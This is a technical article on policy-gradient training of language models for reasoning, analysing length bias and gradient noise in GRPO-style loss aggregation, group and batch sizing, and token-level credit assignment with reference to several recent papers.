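These pushes don't make all text longer. At the first token the prefix is just the prompt, so $q=p$ and the push is zero. Later, some prefixes are better than average and others worse, so their pushes tend to cancel on a parameter that affects all of them equally. But a network can partly distinguish solutions that are going well from those going badly, so training can make the good ones shorter and the bad ones longer. The push towards longer text also weakens as a trajectory grows, because an extra 1,000 tokens changes $1/T$ a tenth as much at 4,000 tokens as at 1,000.

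### Is VL Norm unbiased?

*VL Norm* claims that its rule is unbiased because the weights add up to $1/M$ in every group. This would be true if the expected gradient were the same for responses of every length. But the sampled tokens determine both the length and the gradient, so the expected gradient can vary with length.

The choice between answering and checking is a simple counterexample. Every 1,000-token trajectory through that prefix includes the choice to answer at once, which has a score of +0.5, and every 2,000-token trajectory includes the choice to check, which has a score of −0.5. The advantage averages +0.3 in both groups, so the average credit for the choice is +0.15 in the short trajectories and −0.15 in the long ones. With equal weights, these credits cancel exactly. Giving the short trajectories more weight leaves a net push towards shorter trajectories, and rescaling the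 weights to a fixed sum removes very little of it.

The paper criticises GRPO and DAPO for a different bias, which is that their average update shrinks as responses grow during training. VL Norm corrects this under the paper's assumptions, but this bias concerns step size. For any single group, VL Norm with $\alpha=1$ is GRPO's update multiplied by the harmonic mean length and divided by $M$, so it points in the same direction as GRPO's update and has the same directional bias.

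Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that the bias can lower the success rate, using a model with only three possible outcomes. The model fails after 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds after one step with probability 0.1, and succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.8. Each outcome has its own logit. With weight $1/T$ and the average reward as the baseline, the average update is −0.0019 for the failure's logit, +0.0090 for the quick success and −0.0071 for the slow success. The slow success loses so much probability that the failure becomes more likely, even though the failure's logit falls.

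With these probabilities, the average update lowers the success rate only if the slow success is more than about 33 times as long as the quick one. Schwab also proves that the update's direction can reverse only if lengths vary within the successes or within the failures. A difference in average length between the two groups is not enough. A biased update isn't always worse over a whole training run. In a simulated branching process, the length-normalised rule lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook the undivided one.

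### Do trained models show the length bias?

The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, and the GRPO model's wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially longer than the Dr. GRPO model's. Responses from a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also got longer under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented this.

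The paper's explanation is that a long wrong response spreads its penalty over more tokens, so each token receives less of it. This is the same effect as the push towards length on failing prefixes, and the derivation predicts longer wrong answers. But in this comparison Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and that division can matter by itself. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it improved training at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically distinguishable difference at 7 billion.

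Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the bias, but none establishes its size. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average and left correct ones at 212. The measurement covers only 100 grade-school problems, and no matching run omitted the division. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than fine-tuning with only correct ones. This is also consistent with the bias, though learning from mistakes could lengthen answers for other reasons.

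*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect on training in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. More clipping lets correct responses dominate the update, and the model's answers keep getting shorter. The derivation also predicts this, because if only correct responses contribute, the factor $q-p$ becomes $q$, which is never negative, so the push is towards shorter answers at every prefix.

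The effect on accuracy looks small. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applied the Dr. GRPO correction and repeated its comparison of training on correct and on incorrect responses, and the performance trends stayed the same. *DAPO* reports that averaging the loss within each response failed to penalise long, repetitive gibberish properly. Switching to the token average raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 41 to 42, a small gain on an exam of 30 problems. The researchers valued the change more for steadier training and healthier growth in length.

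*What Broke &amp; Why* makes the opposite objection, that the token average favours length because a long response contributes more to the loss. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on training agents that search and inspect images, also says that long trajectories are overrepresented under this rule. Long trajectories do contribute more in total, but they should, because the gradient of the expected reward is a plain sum over tokens. When all tokens have equal weight, lengthening a response without improving it earns almost zero credit on average, so this part of the objection seems mistaken.

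The other half of the argument in *EviRover*, about noise, has some merit. When a few trajectories are very long, they dominate the update. For two trajectories with weights proportional to 1,000 and 9,000, the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives about 1.2 instead of 2.

### VL Norm in training

*VL Norm* tested the rules with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each batch had 128 prompts with 10 responses each, and responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, or 8,192 in some runs. All the rules in the table used the same advantages, so these runs isolate the effect of how trajectories are combined. The VL Norm rule used $\alpha=1$ for CountDown and 0.75 for mathematics. The figures are accuracies in per cent,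 averaged over eight answers per problem.

| Setting | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| CountDown, 3B, 8,192 tokens | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| CountDown, 7B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 tokens | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

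VL Norm came first in five of the six settings. The claim of up to 2.67 times faster convergence comes from one of them, CountDown with the 3B model, where the researchers added VL Norm to the full DAPO system. DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy at step 1,000 without VL Norm and at step 375 with it.

On CountDown, GRPO beat both DAPO and Dr. GRPO every time, which fits the noise ranking. DAPO and Dr. GRPO also showed spikes in entropy that often came with sudden drops in accuracy. In mathematics, the three older rules differed by under 1.2 points, and GRPO came last with the 7B model.

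The reason VL Norm did better than GRPO is less clear. The published code computes the weights over whatever set of samples it receives. If that set is a whole mini-batch, VL Norm with $\alpha=1$ gives each update the same direction as GRPO and changes only its size. Likewise, the DAPO and Dr. GRPO updates differ only by a scale factor when DAPO divides by the batch's total length. But VL Norm and GRPO differ by 3.6 points on CountDown with the 3B model, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ by up to 2.2. These gaps are about as large as those between rules that weight tokens differently, so either the step size matters a good deal or much of the difference is chance.

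The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread across random seeds, and each figure is the best score a run reached on the test problems. The choice of $\alpha$ also helped, since with $\alpha=1$ the 3B model would have scored 50.6% in mathematics, slightly below GRPO. There seems to be no independent replication so far.

The length bias does not fully explain response length, because longer reasoning can help enough to outweigh it. VL Norm should favour brevity on promising prefixes almost as strongly as GRPO does, but the 7B model's mathematics responses lengthened sharply around steps 300 and 400, as its accuracy rose.

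### Rival rules

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the token average separately over the correct and incorrect responses in a group, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each set. It argues that the ordinary token average gives too much total weight to incorrect responses, which tend to be longer. As evidence, it shows that the training loss stays well above zero under the ordinary token average but close to zero under the proposed rule.

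The loss can drift without any bias in the gradient. While the model still matches the one that wrote the samples, the loss is minus the average advantage per token. If half the responses are correct, with 1,000 tokens each and an advantage of +1, and half are wrong, with 2,000 tokens each and an advantage of −1, the loss is 1/3 regardless of which tokens they contain. The gradient multiplies those advantages by the tokens' scores (the gradients of their log-probabilities), which average to zero.

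Balanced Aggregation has a better justification than the one in its paper. In a large group, it applies one weight to every token of a correct response and another to every token of an incorrect one. With only two possible rewards, this is equivalent to changing the baseline. In the example, the multipliers have the ratio +2/3 to −1/3, as if the baseline had moved from 1/2 to 1/3. If noise is proportional to length, this baseline gives the lowest variance, a modest 11% below that of the usual one, and the average direction of the update doesn't change. The rule also avoids nearly all of GRPO's push on length.

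Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, each on two sets of mathematics problems. The token average had higher peak accuracy than the per-response average in three of the four settings, but by the last step the per-response average was ahead in three. Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three settings, by 2.1 points in one and 0.3 in the other two. The researchers attribute the differences between the models to response lengths, which varied more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but differed more between correct and incorrect responses in Qwen3-1.7B. This explanation is plausible, but most of the accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance.

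The noise ranking doesn't always predict which rule gives steadier training. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), which studies a setting other than ordinary token-by-token generation, reports fewer loss spikes and faster convergence with the token average than with the per-response average.

When agents are trained, one attempt at a task may reach the training program as several separate samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) argues that the number of samples should not affect the update, since it often depends on incidental details such as how the software retokenizes text between turns. It recommends pooling all the tokens of an attempt, averaging over them, and then averaging over attempts. This removes the effect of the sample count, but it is GRPO's rule with $T$ equal to the length of the whole attempt. If some attempts take 5,000 tokens and others 100,000, both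 the reduction in relative noise and the push on length will be larger than in ordinary mathematics training.

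## How much noise do larger groups and batches remove?

Dividing by length lowers relative noise only by shifting weight between trajectories. Sampling more trajectories lowers it more reliably, but the model has to write more text. On mathematics problems, the way trajectories are split into groups matters little if each group has about eight or more. Averaging does little to reduce the noise in credit for a choice that appears in only a few trajectories, and a larger batch doesn't by itself make the model learn more from each trajectory.

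### The two jobs of a group

Training uses a group's trajectories both to compute the baseline and to estimate the gradient. The effects of these two uses are easiest to separate when each trajectory's baseline is the average reward of the other $G-1$ trajectories. Using this baseline changes Dr. GRPO's update only by a constant factor.

Take an incidental word that every trajectory chooses after the same prefix, such as the opening word. Write $\sigma_s^2$ for the variance of its score and $\sigma_R^2$ for the variance of the reward. The word's average credit over one group is

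$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} s_j\,(R_j-\bar R_{-j}) \;=\; \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j} s_j\,(R_j-\bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\bar R_{-j}$ is the average without trajectory $j$. The scores average zero and are independent of the rewards and of each other, so only the squared terms contribute to the variance. The squared deviations of $G$ rewards from their own mean add up to $(G-1)\sigma_R^2$ on average. One prompt therefore gives a variance of $\sigma_s^2\sigma_R^2/(G-1)$, and $B$ prompts with the same reward variance give

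$$\mathrm{Var} \;=\; \frac{\sigma_s^2\,\sigma_R^2}{B\,(G-1)}.$$

If the true success rate were known, it could serve as the baseline, and the denominator would be $BG$. Estimating the baseline is therefore equivalent to losing one trajectory per prompt, which is half of a group of two but only a sixteenth of a group of 16.

Leaving out the baseline entirely can increase the noise far more. The mean squared reward is $p$, compared with a variance of $p(1-p)$, so omitting the baseline multiplies the noise variance by $1/(1-p)$. This factor is 10 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and about 1.1 on one it solves 10% of the time.

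Zhou and colleagues measured these differences on 500 arithmetic questions, using three increasingly capable versions of a half-billion-parameter model. The gradient error was largest without a baseline in every case. With groups of eight, the group average did almost as well as the true success rate, and with groups of 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. This matches the formula, which gives an excess variance of 14% at $G=8$ and 3% at $G=32$.

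When the model chooses "So" or "Thus" at even odds and succeeds half the time, the score variance and the reward variance are both 0.25. The table gives the standard deviation of this habit's credit with groups of 16.

| Uses of the habit per trajectory | 1 prompt, 16 trajectories | 64 prompts, 1,024 trajectories | 1,024 prompts, 16,384 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
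| 10 | 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 160 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.026 |

The last two rows match the earlier trajectories of 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 16,000-token trajectory needs 16 times as many samples to bring the noise back to 0.026.

The formula already includes the loss of signal from groups whose rewards are all equal. Such groups are more common when $G$ is small. At a success rate of 5%, they make up 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32. The average squared deviation, with $G-1$ in the denominator, estimates $\sigma_R^2$ without bias at any group size, so the groups with mixed rewards make up for this loss on average.

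Silent groups, in which every trajectory has the same outcome, matter more when they hold information that the binary reward misses. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a measure of quality to get a signal from them. In a comparison with 512 trajectories per update, it helped most with groups of eight and made almost no difference with groups of 32. This shows that larger groups are silent less often, but not that small groups give a much noisier gradient for the binary reward itself.

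### Prefixes that only one trajectory visits

The calculation for the opening word relies on many draws after the same prefix, but trajectories diverge later in the text. Suppose that solutions to one problem contain a choice between two equally likely continuations every ten tokens. Two solutions then share their first 100 tokens with a probability of about one in a thousand. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs, so on average only 0.12 pairs are still identical after 100 tokens, and about 0.0001 after 200. In a trajectory of 16,000 tokens, nearly every token follows a prefix that appears in no other trajectory in the batch.

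A model could store separate logits for every prefix, as a lookup table would. If one trajectory in a batch of 1,024 reaches some late prefix, writes "Thus" and fails, then with a baseline of one half, the update pushes "Thus" down by 0.25/1,024 at that prefix. Nothing offsets the push if no other trajectory wrote "Thus" there and succeeded.

A batch of 4,096 would cut that push to a quarter of its size but contain four times as many such prefixes. The sum of the squared pushes would therefore fall to a quarter, consistent with the variance formula, but the direction of each push would still depend on a single draw. If the learning rate also rose fourfold, each push would return to its original size.

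A real network shares parameters across contexts, so lowering the probability of "Thus" after one prefix also lowers it after similar ones, and pushes from many contexts combine. The model's general tendency to start sentences with "Thus" may receive 160 draws from each of 1,024 trajectories, so averaging is effective at reducing its noise. The part of a push that is specific to one long prefix isn't averaged, but it does little harm because the model will almost never write that exact prefix again.

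Even a large batch can leave noisy credit for a choice that recurs only rarely, because few of its trajectories contain that choice. Suppose a model sometimes has to choose between two ways of continuing a stalled geometry proof. It picks each with equal probability, and succeeds 60% of the time with one and 40% with the other. With a baseline of one half, each push favours the better method with a probability of 0.6. If the choice arises in only five of a batch's 1,024 trajectories, there is about a 32% chance that most of the pushes favour the worse method. If it arises in all of them, this practically never happens.

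Larger groups don't correct the baseline at a late prefix either, because the group average estimates the chance of success starting from the prompt. A nearly complete solution that is correct so far may have a much higher chance.

### Splitting a fixed number of trajectories

The formula for an incidental token leaves out one reason to use many prompts, which is that different problems teach different things. If an update uses only a few prompts, its direction depends on which ones the program happened to pick. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give an exact formula that includes this effect:

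$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2 \;=\; \frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

Write $S$ for the sum of the scores in a trajectory, $p(x)$ for the success rate on prompt $x$, and $g(x)$ for the average gradient on that prompt. The constants are

$$c_1=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g\|^2,\qquad c_2=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|S\,(R-p(x))-g(x)\big\|^2,$$

$$c_3=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2\mid x]\;\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)\,\big]+\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\|^2 .$$

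So $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ the noise from estimating the baseline. The split follows from writing each trajectory's contribution as

$$S_j(R_j-\bar R_{-j}) \;=\; S_j\,(R_j-p)\;-\;S_j\,(\bar R_{-j}-p).$$

The last term contains only the baseline's error. That error comes from other trajectories, so it is independent of $S_j$ and averages zero. It is therefore uncorrelated with the rest of the estimate, and the variances add. For an incidental token, $g(x)=0$, so $c_1=0$ and $c_2=c_3=\sigma_s^2\sigma_R^2$, and the formula reduces to $\sigma_s^2\sigma_R^2/(B(G-1))$, as before.

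Now fix the number of trajectories per update at $N=BG$. The error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\right).$$

Larger groups mean fewer prompts, which raises $c_1G$, but they improve the baseline, which lowers $c_3/(G-1)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best group size:

$$G^{*} \;=\; 1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

This expression does not depend on the number of trajectories $N$. Gong and colleagues estimated the constants after 150 training steps for three kinds of synthetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and DAPO-Math-17k (from the DAPO project). The table's columns for specific group sizes follow from these estimates and show the error as a multiple of the lowest possible error.

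| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Error at $G=4$ | Error at $G=16$ | Error at $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 5.18 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.87 |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18.1 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 23.5 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

On the two mathematics sets, any group size from 8 to 64 keeps the error within about 10% of the minimum. With groups of 16 on GSM8K, differences between prompts account for under 5% of the error, and nearly all the rest is noise that only more trajectories can remove. Group size matters more on base conversion, where large groups would use most of the budget on repeated attempts at too few prompts.

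Much of the arithmetic on noise assumes that a trajectory's squared score doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. If this held exactly and the average gradients were small, $c_2$ and $c_3$ would be equal. The measured ratio $c_3/c_2$ lies between 0.91 and 1.01, so the assumption is roughly right. A ratio below 1 means trajectories with large squared scores tend to have large squared advantages. Longer wrong answers on problems that the model usually solves would produce this pattern, though Gong and colleagues didn't test that explanation. To save time, they computed the constants from only the last four of the models' 28 blocks of layers, so gradients over all parameters could give different values.

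### Is the best group size universal?

Zhou and colleagues had derived nearly the same rule in March 2026, without the added 1. They called the optimum universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the budget or the number of training steps. The November paper by Gong and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Zhou paper, reports that the best group size changes both between datasets and between checkpoints of one training run.

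The theorems are compatible because they define their constants differently. Zhou and colleagues define each constant as its largest value over all possible model parameters. That maximum stays fixed during training, and so does the optimum calculated from it. Gong and colleagues define the constants for the current model, so these constants change during training. The size their method gave at the first step tended to be too large for later steps, so they estimated it again after 25 steps. In both versions, the optimum for a single update doesn't depend on the budget.

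Zhou and colleagues' training results are weak evidence for universality. With 1,024 trajectories per update on GSM8K, groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy over five runs at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The constants that Gong and colleagues measured for GSM8K imply that moving from groups of 16 to 32 would raise the gradient error by only about 2%, which would be hard to detect with five runs per group size.

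On MATH, another set of mathematics problems, the best group size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 trajectories and 128 for 4,096. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the finite number of training prompts caused the shift, but chance is a simpler explanation, because each figure comes from a single run and all 18 accuracies lie between 74.9% and 78.2%. Drawing prompts without replacement from a finite set does lower $c_1$, but only by a percent or two when 32 or 64 are drawn from several thousand, and $c_1$ would have to fall to about a quarter of its value to double $G^*$.

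The total compute for training may matter more than the budget for one update. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters and found that small groups did better when total compute was low and large groups did better when it was higher. This is consistent with the formula, which minimises the error of one update and doesn't account for how many updates the budget allows. The study also found that models trained with groups of 32 learned most per distinct prompt, but they used eight times as many trajectories per prompt as those trained with groups of four.

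If the optimum changes during training, a program could keep measuring it, but $c_1$ is small and hard to estimate. The obvious method measures how much the average gradient differs between prompts, but sampling noise in these averages inflates the estimate by $c_2/g+c_3/(g(g-1))$ when each average uses $g$ trajectories. On GSM8K, with $g=16$, the inflation would be about 21 times $c_1$, and subtracting it can leave a negative estimate.

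Gong and colleagues therefore correct the estimate and add a penalty for its uncertainty, which guards against choosing very large groups by accident. The penalised estimate gave a lower average gradient error than the two simpler estimates in 27 of 30 combinations of sample sizes. Using it lengthened training by 7% to 10%.

The benefit to the trained model is less certain. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across ten mathematics benchmarks was 40.8% for fixed groups of 4, 43.7% for 8, 44.2% for 16, 41.4% for 32 and 44.5% for 64. The adaptive method reached 45.1%. The formula has a single minimum, so gradient error can't explain why 32 did about three points worse than both 16 and 64. That dip probably reflects variation between runs, and it is several times the adaptive method's 0.6-point lead over the best fixed size.

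Neither paper varied trajectory length, so its effect on the best group size has to be inferred. If a trajectory has 16 times as many uncertain choices and the average gradients stay the same, $c_2$ and $c_3$ grow about 16-fold while $c_1$ doesn't change. Because the formula takes a square root, $G^*-1$ becomes four times as large. For the GSM8K values, the best group size would rise from 18 to about 69. Keeping groups of 16 would leave the total error less than 4% above its minimum, but even that minimum would be about 15 times as large as at the original length. So longer trajectories favour larger groups, but choosing the best size would do very little to offset the added noise.

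The optimum would move less if longer trajectories also contained more decisive choices, because gradients would then differ more between prompts and $c_1$ would grow too. If $c_1$ and $c_3$ grew at the same rate, the optimum would stay the same.

### Larger batches or smaller steps

A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but it uses up the budget in fewer updates. Suppose that training uses $M$ trajectories in total, with $N$ per batch, so that it makes $M/N$ updates with learning rate $\eta$. If the steps are small enough that the average gradient $g$ hardly changes, the parameters move along $g$ by

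$$\eta\,\frac{M}{N}\,\|g\| .$$

The noise in separate updates is independent, so it accumulates as a random walk. With a variance of $V$ per trajectory, its typical size after all the updates is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}} \;=\; \eta\,\frac{\sqrt{MV}}{N}.$$

Dividing the signal by the noise removes both the learning rate and the batch size:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \;=\; \|g\|\sqrt{\frac{M}{V}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{M}{\nu}},$$

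where $\nu$ is the noise scale. The table shows what happens when the batch becomes four times as large and the total number of trajectories stays fixed.

| Learning rate | Change in learning rate | Accumulated signal | Accumulated noise | Ratio of signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | One quarter | One quarter | Unchanged |
| Square-root scaling | Doubled | One half | One half | Unchanged |
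| Linear scaling | Quadrupled | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

At a constant learning rate, the larger batch appears to reduce random drift only because the model has moved less in every direction. Making the same progress with the larger batch would take four times as many trajectories. This would double the ratio, but the original batch with a quarter of the learning rate would achieve the same result with that many trajectories.

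In the wording-habit example, the noise scale was 4,024 for trajectories of 16,000 tokens and 274 for trajectories of 1,000 tokens. After 102,400 trajectories, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 5 for the long trajectories and 19 for the short ones. These ratios are the same whether training made 100 updates of 1,024 trajectories or 25 updates of 4,096.

Linear scaling eventually stops because large steps overshoot. In a simple model from McCandlish and colleagues, the limit is near the noise scale, $\nu$. If the learning rate suits the batch, the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance is proportional to $1+\nu/N$, so the number of trajectories is proportional to $N+\nu$. When $N$ is far below $\nu$, doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates and barely changes the number of trajectories. When $N$ is far above $\nu$, doubling it saves few updates and nearly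 doubles the number of trajectories. *LIBRA* (2026), a system that adjusts batch size during language-model training, therefore uses the noise scale to approximate the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns.

For a batch of 1,024, $N+\nu$ is 1,298 for the short trajectories and 5,048 for the long ones. The long trajectories therefore need about four times as many updates, and each update contains 16 times as much text.

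### What Adam changes

When noise dominates, the typical gradient size that Adam divides by is proportional to $\sqrt{V/N}$, so Adam multiplies the gradient by something close to

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{V}} .$$

This amounts to a learning rate that already grows with the square root of the batch size. If the program also raises $\eta$ with the square root of $N$, the combined effect grows linearly with $N$. Under Adam, the square-root rule should therefore keep learning per trajectory the same. With a fixed $\eta$, doubling the batch should increase the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4.

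The same expression implies that if the noise variance becomes 16 times as large, Adam's steps stay about the same size, but the part of each step that follows the average gradient falls to a quarter of what it was. Longer trajectories would then slow learning without making the parameters drift any faster per update. Training would need more updates to make the same progress, and the parameters would drift during each one.

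### A test with up to 32,768 trajectories per update

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote *The Optimal Token Baseline*) tested the square-root rule in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO and Adam on 4,853 mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses of up to about 16,000 tokens each. They used each batch for only one update. Batches ranged from 64 to 4,096 prompts, and the learning rate was $10^{-6}$ at 128 prompts and scaled with the square root of the number of prompts.

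Runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch followed similar learning curves when plotted against the number of trajectories. Runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts learned less per trajectory. The table shows what each run needed to reach 77% accuracy on the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. All rows use square-root scaling except the last, which keeps the learning rate at its reference value.

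| Prompts per batch | Trajectories per batch | Updates | Trajectories in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, fixed learning rate | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

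The four totals are only roughly equal. They appear identical partly because the researchers compared the runs at checkpoints about 41,000 trajectories apart and counted the run with 256 prompts as having reached the target at 76.7%. Even so, 15 updates did about as much as 120, which strongly supports the square-root rule within this range.

Larger batches saved up to 29% of the time because they used the hardware more fully, not because they removed noise. Responses are generated token by token, so hardware sits partly idle when few are in progress. Going from 128 to 256 prompts increased the time for collecting responses by only 53%. The time for updating the parameters roughly doubled, as expected with twice as much text.

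A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but this helps little unless the optimizer also takes larger steps. In the run with the fixed learning rate, doubling the batch size raised the number of trajectories needed by 67%, or by 50% to 67% allowing for the spacing of the checkpoints. This increase is clearly different from zero and somewhat larger than the 41% that the simple theory of Adam predicts.

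The gradient norms allow a rough estimate of the noise scale in these runs, because the expected squared norm of a batch gradient is proportional to $1+\nu/N$. If noise dominates, doubling the batch multiplies the norm by about 0.71. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, Li and colleagues measured 0.823. Solving

$$\frac{1+\nu/32{,}768}{1+\nu/16{,}384} \;=\; 0.823^2$$

gives a noise scale of about 30,000 trajectories. This value also predicts that, between 64 and 1,024 prompts, the norm should fall roughly as the batch size to the power −0.46. The measured exponent was −0.468. With $\nu$ at 30,000, the rule $N+\nu$ predicts that the two largest batches should need 1.5 and 2.0 times as many trajectories as the batch of 1,024. The experiment gave 1.6 for both, which is reasonable agreement given the coarse checkpoints.

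The estimate still needs caution because it relies on median norms from models trained with different learning rates, and on a sampler that favoured problems with success rates near one half. The same calculation also fails for a similar PPO experiment by Li and colleagues, which used an internal model and one response per prompt. In that experiment, the norm fell almost as fast as pure noise would as the batch grew to 2,048 responses, then fell by only about 10% when the batch doubled again. No single noise scale produces such an abrupt change. The learning curves stayed together up to 2,048 responses per batch and separated at 4,096.

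Li and colleagues also compared groups of eight with groups of 16 while keeping the total at 1,024 or 2,048 trajectories per update. The learning curves and gradient norms were similar within each pair. Based on the constants for DAPO-Math-17k, the source of these problems, gradient error should differ by about 5% between the two group sizes, which is too little to see in such curves. Larger groups could still help for reasons other than noise. According to Li and colleagues, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) favors larger groups partly because fewer of them are silent on hard problems, but also because they sharpen existing solutions and reduce interference between problems.

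All these runs used the same limit on response length. If the noise scale grows in proportion to length, the range in which larger batches require no extra trajectories should grow with it. Training on longer responses could then use more hardware in parallel, though the total number of trajectories would still rise. In another comparison, Wei and colleagues used batch sizes to test whether enough extra sampling lets GRPO catch up with a method that uses a critic.

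## Can finer credit remove the noise at its source?

Finer credit could remove the noise in principle. Given the chance of success after every prefix, training could credit each token with the change it caused, and incidental text would add no noise at any length. In practice, training has to estimate those chances, and the estimates are biased or noisy, or take a lot of compute. Critics help most when each update uses few trajectories. Rules that reweight tokens need less compute and have raised benchmark scores, but their updates to incidental tokens may not average to zero.

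### Credit for the change in the chance of success

Write $V(h)$ for the chance of success from prefix $h$, and $h_t$ for the prefix just before token $t$. The ideal advantage for token $t$ is the change it causes:

$$\Delta_t \;=\; V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t).$$

$V$ equals the success rate $p$ at the prompt and the reward $R$ after the last token. An incidental token does not change $V$, so its advantage is zero in every trajectory, whereas its credit under a broadcast reward is zero only on average.

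Using $\Delta_t$ instead of $R$ doesn't change the average gradient. Given the prefix, $V(h_t)$ is a constant baseline and $V(h_{t+1})$ is the average reward after the token, so $\Delta_t s_t$ has the same average as $R\,s_t$.

The changes add up to $R-p$. Squaring this sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}(R-p)^2 \;=\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2] \;+\; 2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_j].$$

The cross terms vanish for the same reason as they did for scores. By the time the model chooses token $j$, the earlier change $\Delta_i$ is fixed, and $\Delta_j$ averages zero because $V(h_j)$ is already the average of what can follow. For a reward of 0 or 1, the left side is $p(1-p)$, and so

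$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2] \;=\; p(1-p)$$

at any length. A broadcast reward gives every token the advantage $R-p$, so the same sum is $T\,p(1-p)$. In logit space a token's squared score is at most 2, so under ideal credit the mean squared credits of all tokens add up to at most $2p(1-p)$, whether the trajectory has 1,000 tokens or 16,000.

Suppose only the fourth step of a ten-step trajectory affects the outcome. The model gets that step right half the time and succeeds exactly when it does.

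| Advantage | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–10 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, $R-p$ | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 2.5 |
| $V$ as a baseline, $R-V(h_t)$ | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ideal, $\Delta_t$ | 0 | ±0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The middle row uses $V$ only as a baseline, comparing the final reward with the chance of success just before each token. This removes the noise from the six steps after the outcome is settled. The three steps before it are still noisy because their credit depends on $R$, which includes the luck of step 4.

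In general, $R-V(h_t)$ is the sum of all changes from token $t$ onwards, so a change at position $k$ adds noise to the $k$ tokens up to and including it:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(R-V(h_t))^2\big] \;=\; \sum_k k\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k^2].$$

If the outcome becomes clear at a steady rate over the trajectory, a perfect baseline halves the noise of a broadcast reward, but the remaining noise still grows linearly with length. The baseline removes nearly all of the noise if one early choice determines the outcome, and none of it if the last token does.

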